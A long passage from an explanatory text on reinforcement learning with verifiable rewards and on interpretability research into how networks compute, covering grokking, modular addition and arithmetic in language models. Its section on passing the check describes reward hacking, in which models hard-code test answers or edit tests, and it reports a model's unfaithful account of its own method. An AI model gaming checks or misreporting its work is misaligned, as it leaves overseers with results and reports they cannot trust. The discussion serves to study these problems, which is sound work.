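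They first trained a transformer to predict the next token on these examples. As earlier results would suggest, it learned the long outputs quickly and never learned to compute the parity in one step. It also learned how common each kind was, so it wrote a long output about 25 per cent of the time. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, its accuracy was 62.5 per cent:

- The long outputs, a quarter of the total, were all correct, which gives 25 per cent.
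- The short outputs, three quarters of the total, were coin flips, and half of 75 per cent is 37.5 per cent.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even after more than ten million examples. This happened because of the first two tokens. Let p be the share of long examples.

1. A long output always starts with x₁. A short one starts with the parity, which the model can't predict, so it equals x₁ half of the time. The first token is therefore x₁ with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. This is more than one half, so the model writes x₁.
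2. Among outputs that start with x₁, the share of long ones is p divided by (1 + p)/2, which is 2p/(1 + p). In the remaining share, (1 − p)/(1 + p), the next token is the end marker.
3. The model continues only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means that p is greater than one third.

When p is 25 per cent, the long continuation has a probability of 40 per cent and the end marker 60 per cent. The model therefore writes x₁ and stops, but x₁ equals the parity only half of the time. In the experiments, accuracy also jumped from chance to perfect when p reached about one third.

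Reinforcement learning moves the model past this threshold. The easiest method to understand is the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), in which the model writes many outputs and trains only on the correct ones. All the long outputs are correct, but only half of the short ones are. The share of long outputs therefore rises from p to p/(p + (1 − p)/2), which is 2p/(1 + p), and the odds of a long output double.

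| Round | Long outputs | Odds, long to short | Accuracy with random choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 1 to 3 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 2 to 3 | 70% |
| 2 | 57% | 4 to 3 | 79% |
| 3 | 73% | 8 to 3 | 86% |

After one round the share is above one third, so greedy decoding should give long, correct outputs on every input. In experiments with STaR, GRPO and an older policy-gradient method, accuracy under greedy decoding rose as expected, from chance to 100 per cent after very little further training, and the outputs grew from 1 token to 50. However, STaR was unstable when only the final answer was rewarded and tokens were chosen very randomly. Switching to rewards too early could also fail, because the model had not yet learned the long outputs properly.

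Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of linear predictors trained with STaR, using a reward that checks the whole output. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, where p is the initial fraction of long examples. Nine doublings are enough to raise that fraction from one in 1,000 to more than one third, and nineteen are enough if it starts at one in a million.

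The theorem assumes that long examples are not exponentially rare. If their share shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n for n bits, the total training time is polynomial. A share of 1/n², for example, is 1 in 2,500 for 50 bits. With a share of 2⁻ⁿ, also for 50 bits, the model would need about 10¹⁵ examples to see a long one, and until then the rewards would have no long examples to amplify.

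The steps still come from the people who wrote the long examples. Anyone able to sort the examples could delete the short ones and get the same result without rewards. But nobody has sorted the text on the web like this, and the theorem gives a good reason to think that training on rewards can do the sorting when worked solutions are uncommon.

Multiplication gave similar results. A small transformer was trained to multiply five-digit numbers, with steps included in a quarter of the examples. It got almost nothing right under greedy decoding, but improved rapidly once rewards began. A blind guess at the ten-digit product is right once in 10¹⁰ tries, so selecting correct outputs removes nearly all the short ones, which skip the steps, in a single round. But with seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the examples, the model didn't learn the long outputs in any of three runs, so rewards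 couldn't help.

They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems with only 5 per cent of the worked solutions left in. Rewards quickly raised its accuracy to that of the same model trained on all the solutions. Accuracy then kept rising, and the outputs stopped resembling the training examples. They attribute this to the model by then drawing on its earlier training on text.

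### New abilities or sharper old ones

In the parity experiment, the model could already write correct long outputs, and the rewards only made them more common. Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards ever does more than this.

Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 and pass@k for large k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and after training it solves one 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

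*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, based on several language models tested before and after training with a verifier. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. The original models also gave high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

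They conclude that the trained models' abilities come from the original models and don't go beyond them. By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

Lucky guesses complicate this evidence. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. For five of the six AIME problems they could judge, the original model had produced at least one solution with correct reasoning. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing almost never passes all the tests. Their finding therefore seems sound for the models they tried, all of which started with some chance of success.

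In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks with no such chance. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles in which the model uses a programming language invented for the purpose to write a program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights made 128 attempts at each problem and never passed all the tests.

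Rewarding only programs that passed every test did not improve the model, because every reward was zero. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised that share at first, but it soon levelled off with almost no program passing every test. The reward was then switched back to full passes only. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly. By the end, the model solved the whole family of tasks.

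This is strong evidence against the view that rewards can only sharpen abilities a model visibly has. It doesn't prove that the original model's chance of success was zero, because 128 failures on each of 100 test problems are compatible with an average success rate of about 1 in 4,000. But nobody would say that a model with such a low success rate can do the task. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an earlier study in which prolonged training extended what a model could solve, again on puzzles where the original model did badly.

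*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) combines parts of both views. It argues that training on rewards improves sub-tasks the model can already solve, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it never produced before. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, without having learned any new sub-task.

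In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two language models of 12 and 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. On most mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original models rarely solved, the larger model's pass@1 rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1,024 rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

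They also used a language model to sort solutions by strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification. Across 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Some of these strategies were probably rare rather than absent before training, since a strategy used 5 per cent of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time.

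Cheng and colleagues therefore describe training as changing which strategies the model prefers, a change that carries over to similar problems. If algebra always works on the training problems, the model may stop checking cases one by one on a problem that requires it. But if training favours a previously rare strategy that happens to suit the new task, the model will solve more problems than before.

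Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced a model's improvement from training on rewards to individual tokens. The training had raised the 4-billion-weight model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent. They let the original model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the trained model's first choice wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected only about 4 per cent of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.44 per cent, which is 90.5 per cent of the improvement from training. Forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised pass@1 to 13.23 per cent.

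Making the original model favour its most probable solutions brought no gain on these problems, so sharpening in that narrow sense can't explain the improvement. The original model could generate nearly all of a good solution, but it made the wrong choice at a few points that determined the rest of the solution.

These results conflict less than the dispute suggests. Rewards mostly make success more reliable when a model already solves a problem occasionally, though they may also make the model less likely to try other approaches. They can still teach a model to solve problems it almost never solved before, provided that partial credit or easier problems lead it towards a solution.

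For automation, pass@1 usually matters more than pass@1,024, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. People can run the original model many times if they have a fast verifier, but otherwise they need the reliability that training on rewards provides.

### Whether everything that can be checked can be automated

Karpathy turned this kind of training into a general claim in November 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes on his weblog. Karpathy says that verifiability is now the best predictor of which tasks AI will take over, because a model can practise a verifiable task. He sets three conditions:

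- *Resettable:* the model can start a new attempt.
- *Efficient:* it can make many attempts.
- *Rewardable:* an automatic process can score each attempt.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, had made a similar claim earlier that year in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He notes that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do, and that people can make checking easier by preparing, for example, an answer key or a good set of tests. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He adds that people should agree on what counts as a good solution, and that the check should closely match real quality and be able to rank solutions.

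Breaking a cipher meets all three of Karpathy's conditions but is still infeasible. Suppose a model must find the secret 128-bit key used to encrypt some messages whose contents are known. A program can check a proposed key almost instantly, and the model can try any number of them. But there are far too many keys to try them all, and with a well-designed cipher, a key with one wrong bit decrypts no better than any other wrong key. Learning therefore also requires that some attempts succeed or earn partial credit that leads towards success.

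Wei's wording allows for this, since finding the key may not count as "possible to solve". But then the difficult part of the prediction depends on that phrase, and nobody can check in advance whether it applies. He also suggests turning a pass-or-fail check into a graded one by averaging over many problems. This doesn't help with the DELTA puzzles, because the scores are all zero and so is their average.

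Mathematics and programming support the claim much better. In another passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes training on verifiable rewards as the major new stage that developers added in 2025, and says it led models to break problems into intermediate calculations. Willison (2026) says that coding agents, which are language models that write and run code, became really good in November 2025. As an example, he cites a sharp rise from December in code contributions by Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify. One executive's activity is weak evidence of automation, but such a jump is plausible in programming because a computer can run the tests.

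The controlled experiments of 2026 support a narrower claim, that a verifier for one task helps most with that task. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped with programming but not with everything else. People who want to automate another task may therefore need to build another verifier. A verifier alone was also not enough for the 4-billion-weight model that Zhang and colleagues trained, which still failed on four in five AIME problems even though a program can check those answers instantly. Larger models do much better.

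Verification during training also differs from verification in use. *rethinking verifiability*, an essay by Yegon Kim, distinguishes problems whose answers can be checked directly, such as programming tasks that come with tests, from problems that merely resemble ones with known answers. In training on competition mathematics, the verifier compares the model's answer with an answer key. A new problem has no key, so the model's answer can be trusted only as far as its performance on similar problems justifies.

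Answer keys are also scarce. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by using ordinary text as the key. Their model writes out its reasoning before predicting the next token, and it is rewarded if the prediction matches the text. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics solutions, its accuracy was 23.75 per cent, compared with 20.43 per cent for the original model predicting without reasoning first. The method could supply rewards for any subject that people write about. But it rewards the model for matching the text, so when an author makes a common mistake, it favours repeating the mistake over correcting it.

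Many important tasks fail Karpathy's conditions. Wei's example is a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test. The school reform mentioned earlier fails all three conditions, since nobody can rerun a pupil's childhood, try thousands of versions or get a score before the pupil is middle-aged. A simulation can supply quick rewards in such cases, but then the model learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in reality.

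### Reward models and rubrics

If no program can check an output, developers can train a network to predict people's judgements of it. People compare two outputs for the same input and say which they prefer. The network, called a reward model, gives each output a score, and training adjusts its weights so that the preferred output tends to score higher. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If d is 2, the probability is 88 per cent. Policy-gradient training then uses the score in place of the verifier.

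This greatly extends the range of tasks, because people can say which of two summaries is better without being able to write a perfect one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts such preferences with checks of correctness, such as test pass rates or proof validity. Preferences depend on what the judges notice. If the judges reward confident answers or miss false citations, the reward model learns to do the same.

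The reward model has also learned from a finite set of pairs, so the earlier points about such sets apply to it. Low average error is less reassuring here because training searches for outputs with high scores. If the reward model is accurate except for one bad output in 10,000, to which it gives the top score, a person who reads a few hundred outputs will probably never see the mistake. But a training run that produces a million outputs will include about 100 of these bad ones, and training will make each of them more probable.

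Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022 by using one reward model as the true standard and training others to imitate it. As they optimised outputs against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell. Dong and colleagues give this weakness and the cost of collecting preferences as reasons to prefer rewards based on fixed rules.

A rubric breaks the judgement into parts. For a summary of a medical trial, an expert might list ten items, such as stating the number of patients, reporting the main side effect and making no claim that the trial doesn't support. A language model then checks each item, and the reward is the number of items satisfied. This gives partial credit, which a single verdict wouldn't, so a summary that satisfies six items scores higher than one that satisfies five. Writing the items down also lets other experts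 criticise the standard.

But writing a rubric requires people to say what makes an output good, which examples were supposed to make unnecessary. So the reward leaves out whatever they can't put into words. A summary can satisfy every item in the rubric and still be confusing, and the language model that checks the items can misjudge any of them.

### Wishes that a reward can't express

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception and language. The same year, Abel, Dabney and colleagues, including Singh and Precup, asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* whether a reward can always express what someone wants. They studied the standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation and action.

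They proved that no reward of this kind can express certain simple wishes. For example, a robot's owner may want it to turn the same way at two junctions, whether left or right.

1. Give each turn any reward: L₁ and R₁ for left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ at the second.
2. The acceptable routes earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂. The unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂.
3. If both acceptable routes earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would also earn more in total.
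4. Each pair's total is L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so this is impossible.

The owner's wish is a parity function of two turns, and no sum of separate scores can express it. A reward can express it if the robot remembers its first turn, or if the reward depends on the whole route. A verifier that scores a complete output can therefore express this wish. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient method for finding a suitable reward for a given wish, or determining that none exists. *Reward is enough* concerns the abilities that maximising some reward would produce, so their theorem does not refute it. But the theorem does mean that a person who wants a particular behaviour may have to make the reward depend on more of the history.

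Prohibitions cause a different problem because training maximises average reward, so other rewards can outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule. Suppose the penalty for revealing a card number is 1,000 points and a certain style of reply has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing one. The expected penalty is 0.001 points, so if customers rate that style 0.01 points higher, training will favour it. A larger penalty changes the trade-off, but a rare event may never occur in training, and then the penalty has no effect however large it is.

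### Passing the check without doing the task

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward without doing what people wanted. For example, if a programming task has three visible tests, the model can write a function that recognises the three test inputs and returns the expected outputs, and the verifier will give it the same full reward as an honest solution. If the model can edit files, it may be able to get that reward by changing the tests instead.

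Selection by reward can spread such behaviour quickly, in the same way that it spread long outputs in the parity experiment. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds once in 1,000 times, while the model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts and cheating always passes the check. Then 0.099 per cent of all attempts are honest successes and 1 per cent are successful cheats. If the model trains only on attempts that passed, 91 per cent of its training examples are cheats after one round.

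If a detector catches nine cheats out of ten, about half of the remaining examples are still cheats that it missed. On an easier task where half of the honest attempts succeed, only about 2 per cent of the passing attempts would be cheats even without a detector. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the model can't yet do, which are often the ones people most want to automate.

A model can also give the right answer with reasoning that doesn't support it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested models trained on rewards for final answers. It measured how much a model's answer changed when its written reasoning was cut short, and used a second model to check whether the reasoning pointed clearly to one answer. Rewarding the final answer did not ensure that the reasoning affected the answer or that others could check it. This matters because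 people hope to catch cheating by reading a model's chain of thought.

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. For a hypothetical model that often cheats, counting cheating as success rather than failure could raise the estimate from 10 hours to 240, for example.

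## Which procedure the trained network carries out

Input-output pairs and rewards constrain what a network outputs, but neither specifies how the network must compute it. A function assigns an output to each input, and a procedure is a way of computing that output. One function can have many procedures. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by performing 99 additions, or it can multiply 100 by 101 and halve the result, and it returns 5,050 either way.

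Two procedures can agree on every tested input and still differ on untested ones. For example, a lookup table with 10,000 entries can store the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so it matches an addition algorithm on all of those pairs. The algorithm also gives 101 for 100 + 1, but the table has no entry for it.

### Evidence that tells procedures apart

The simplest test is to score the network on held-out inputs. A network that has only stored its training examples can only guess on these. A good score rules out a plain table, but it doesn't show which rule the network uses instead. Suppose the task is addition and training covers a random 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers. A table that ignores the order of the two numbers can answer 5 + 3 from a stored 3 + 5, so it gets about 30 per cent of the held-out pairs right.

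Inputs longer than any in training are a harder test, because rules that work only within the training range fail on them. Researchers can also overwrite an internal value while the network runs and see how the output changes. Suppose a network adds 27 and 15 column by column, and one unit seems to hold the carry from 7 + 5. Setting that unit to zero should change the answer from 42 to 32. If the answer stays at 42, either the unit doesn't hold the carry or another part of the network holds it too.

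Interventions such as ablation, which removes part of the network's computation, give the most direct evidence of which procedure the network carries out. But a researcher needs a guess about the procedure to plan an intervention.

### From memorising to an algorithm

The best-understood case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113.

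Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of operations like this one, mostly modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 14 comes after 13. In one run, they trained a network on half of the table for modular division. It got nearly all the training pairs right within 1,000 steps, but for about 100,000 steps it showed very little sign of learning the other half. It reached near-perfect accuracy on that half after almost a million steps. They named this delayed success grokking.

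The networks did not generalise on every operation. With x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the training examples, even with 95 per cent of the table to train on. A very short program can compute this operation, so a short program and plenty of examples were not enough to make the networks generalise.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113, or about 3,830 pairs. It soon fitted all of them, and after about 10,000 passes through the training set its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. The trained network adds in four steps:

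1. It places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at ka/113 of a full turn, and the network represents this position by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the positions of a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine. The result is the position of a + b. Going past a full turn returns to the start of the circle, which takes care of the remainder.
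3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle for c and takes the cosine of what is left. The cosine is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 50 is at 22/113. These add up to 66/113, which is also the position of 37, the right answer. But the wrong answer 45 is at 65/113, so this frequency alone barely separates the two. Adding the other four frequencies separates them more clearly, as the table shows for the case where all five count equally.

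| Possible answer to 100 + 50 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 (wrong) | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nobody put trigonometry into the training data, which contained only sums and their answers.

The ablations are the strongest evidence for this account. The last part of the network mainly uses ten directions in the internal values, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten, the loss fell by half, whereas it should have risen if the account had missed something important. When they removed these ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network gets by giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas.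 Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3 per cent.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) later checked the same account against a set of formal conditions for a correct explanation, and it passed.

Knowing the procedure also let Nanda and colleagues track how it developed during training. The network memorised the training pairs for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, its answers on those pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but it still did badly on the held-out pairs. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped only in the last phase, as it lost its memorised answers. As with sparse parities, steady internal progress came well before the jump in accuracy.

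### Two algorithms for the same sum

Training can also find algorithms other than the trigonometric one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

The network with ordinary attention added angles as above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other used a procedure they call Pizza, which is easiest to see on a clock face:

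1. Put both numbers on the circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 1 and 5, it lies in the direction of 3.
3. Find which line through the centre of the clock the midpoint lies on. The pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 7 and 11 all add to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Each possible sum has its own line.

The Clock algorithm must multiply values from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, and ordinary units can easily compute an absolute value as [x] + [−x], where the brackets replace negative numbers with zero.

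Pizza, unlike Clock, can't distinguish the sums of pairs whose numbers are opposite each other on the clock face. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs give weak signals.

The network compensates for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4 per cent. The Clock network still got every sum right with three. On single circles, a formula for the Pizza algorithm accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's output scores, compared with about 75 per cent for a Clock formula.

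They then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. These two procedures cover only a minority of the runs. Among networks that learned the task perfectly, 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with about 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

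Some researchers dispute that Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits from both designs. They analyzed whole groups of units together instead of one unit at a time, and concluded that both designs carry out the same algorithm and that their internal representations have equivalent shapes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the shared procedure as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

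The dispute is partly about when two procedures count as the same. Described broadly, both networks combine several imperfect clues until one answer stands out. But predicting a network's mistakes requires a more detailed description, because a network that relies on midpoints is weakest on opposite pairs.

### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and its procedures look less tidy. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that even small transformers trained only to add process each digit of a long number in a separate stream and use different algorithms for different digit positions.

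In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, traced which internal features contributed to an answer, and checked the main connections by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

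- One path estimates the size of the answer and puts it near 92.
- The other works out the last digit exactly. It has in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer, though neither could alone.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. Nothing they traced in the model matched this description. The model learned to describe addition from people's explanations, but it learned to add by being trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that training makes the two agree. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about the method. The researchers also said that tracing gave them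 a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with several open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they identified the units that matter most for simple arithmetic. Many of these each respond to a single numerical pattern, such as an operand or an answer in a certain range, and make the matching answers more likely. This "bag of heuristics", which has no fixed order of steps, accounted for most of the models' correct answers.

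A few such rules can together identify a single answer. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178. These have different remainders when divided by 3, so a third rule about remainders is enough to pick out 158.

The models do more than memorise, because their rules apply to many sums that were never in the training text. But each rule covers a limited range, and a rule about answers from 150 to 180 does not help with a nine-digit number. These studies examined models that answer immediately. If a model writes out its working, each step can be a small sum that its rules cover well, and the written steps supply the order that the bag of heuristics lacks.

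### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Good predictions can come from a procedure very unlike the process that produced the data. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity, and Kepler's description works well for predicting one planet's position. Newton's law also covers falling apples and spacecraft, for which a table of planetary ellipses is useless.

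Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested which of these a transformer is closer to in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the next positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. They reasoned that a model already using forces to predict motion should learn this easily and get it right on new cases.

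A search for the formula that best described the forces predicted by the model produced one that made no physical sense, and the formula changed with the set of solar systems used. The model seems to have learned different shortcuts for different cases. This kind of test shows what a model can easily learn next, so it can't rule out some trace of Newton's law in the weights. It is still good evidence that the model's predictions did not rest on one general law.

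In a study published in 2024, Vafa and others tested a transformer trained on New York taxi routes. It gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent, whereas a driver with a correct map would have gone round the closures.

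### Longer inputs

Parity shows why a network can be right on every input of one length and wrong on longer ones. For four bits, the earlier formula is c − 2[c − 1] + 2[c − 2] − 2[c − 3], where c is the number of ones. With five ones it gives −1, and with six it gives −2, but the right answers are 1 and 0. The formula is right on every four-bit input, so no test on four bits could reveal the problem.

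Transformers often fail in this way. Their accuracy can be perfect on sums or parities of the lengths in their training set, then collapse when the input is a little longer. A network that follows the right procedure but gets one digit in 1,000 wrong would still get about 90 per cent of hundred-digit sums completely right, so occasional errors can explain a gradual decline. A collapse just beyond the training length suggests that the procedure itself doesn't work for longer inputs.

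Part of the trouble comes from how a transformer represents position. If it has never seen a twenty-first digit, the weights that deal with that position have had no training. The usual way of writing numbers also makes addition harder. The model has to write the leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on a carry from the far right, as in 4,999 + 1. If the model writes the digits in reverse order, each new one depends on just two input digits and one carry, however long the numbers are.

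In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues at Apple conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will probably handle longer ones if a short program in a certain small programming language solves the task for all lengths. The language contains only operations that a transformer can easily carry out at any length. Ordinary addition and parity have no such short program, but changing the format can create one, for instance by reversing the digits and marking each digit's place.

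Later experiments support the idea that format matters. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a label for its position in its number. With these labels, transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99 per cent accuracy when adding 100-digit numbers.

This success is fragile, however. Also in 2024, Yongchao Zhou, Uri Alon and colleagues trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, and the best one handled 100 digits with over 98 per cent accuracy. Other networks with the same design and data did much worse, although they differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. All the networks fitted the training lengths, so the researchers could tell which had learned a general procedure only by testing them on longer sums.

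### Learning as a search for programs

An ambitious hypothesis common among researchers who study the internals of neural networks is that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A "program" here is a solution built from small pieces that each use only a few inputs. In this view, training does something like what Solomonoff induction does in theory, but by a different method and in feasible time.

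Modular addition is the clearest evidence, because the network replaced thousands of stored answers with one compact method. Image recognition is a more realistic case. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how an image network called InceptionV1 recognises cars. Some units respond to windows, wheels or car bodies, and a later unit responds when these appear in the right arrangement. The network detects these parts from edges and curves, and it uses the same edge detectors for many other objects.

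Other evidence is indirect. A network that can fit random labels can still do well on new images when it is trained on real labels, as we would expect if training favored simple programs. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations when trained on the same images, which may mean that their solutions are related.

Supporters admit two large gaps. First, nobody has said exactly what a program is inside a network. Programs are discrete, and changing one instruction can greatly change what the program does, while a network's weights vary continuously. Someone can gradually change weights that carry out one procedure into weights that carry out another, with no obvious point at which the first program becomes the second. The function alone doesn't identify the program either, since a full lookup table and the trigonometric algorithm compute the same function.

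The second gap is in explaining how training finds a short program. Known general methods for finding one take exponential time or worse, while gradient descent only makes small changes to its current weights. One still speculative suggestion is that simple programs lie along downhill paths towards more complicated ones, as in the staircase functions described earlier. This can't be true of every target, because parity has a one-line program that gradient descent fails to find.

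One objection is that the hypothesis only renames function fitting. Programs compute functions, so any method that fits a function to data can be said to search for programs. Defenders reply that their claim is more specific. Fitting a straight line limits the solution to a narrow class in advance, whereas a large network can represent almost any efficient program. Yet they say training tends to pick solutions made of reusable parts, which the phrase "function fitting" gives no reason to expect. Some critics answer that this is too obvious to need a name, since it is hard to imagine what else a successful network could be doing. They expect networks to resemble evolved organisms, with many separate parts but also many untidy connections between them.

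The reply answers the charge that the hypothesis is empty, but the evidence for the hypothesis is selective. Researchers have fully worked out the procedure in only a few small networks. Messy results elsewhere don't refute the hypothesis, because a real program can look messy when examined at the wrong level. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip running video games and learned little about how it worked. But the hypothesis is hard to test if neat circuits count in its favour and messy ones don't count against it. The arithmetic rules in Llama 3 are also small reusable pieces, so they fit the hypothesis in a loose sense, but together they don't form a procedure that works for all numbers. For automation, whether a network's procedure works in all cases matters more than whether it is called a program.

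### What favours one procedure over another

When several procedures fit the training pairs, something other than the pairs determines which one the network learns. In modular addition, one influence is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Storing answers takes more weight for every extra pair, while the trigonometric algorithm needs about the same amount however many pairs there are.

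*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds a theory on this comparison. Memorising needs smaller weights than the algorithm when there are few pairs, but larger ones above some number of pairs. The theory predicts that a network that already generalises will return to memorising if it trains further on a much smaller set. Experiments confirmed this surprising prediction, which is good evidence that the size of the weights required determines which procedure the network uses.

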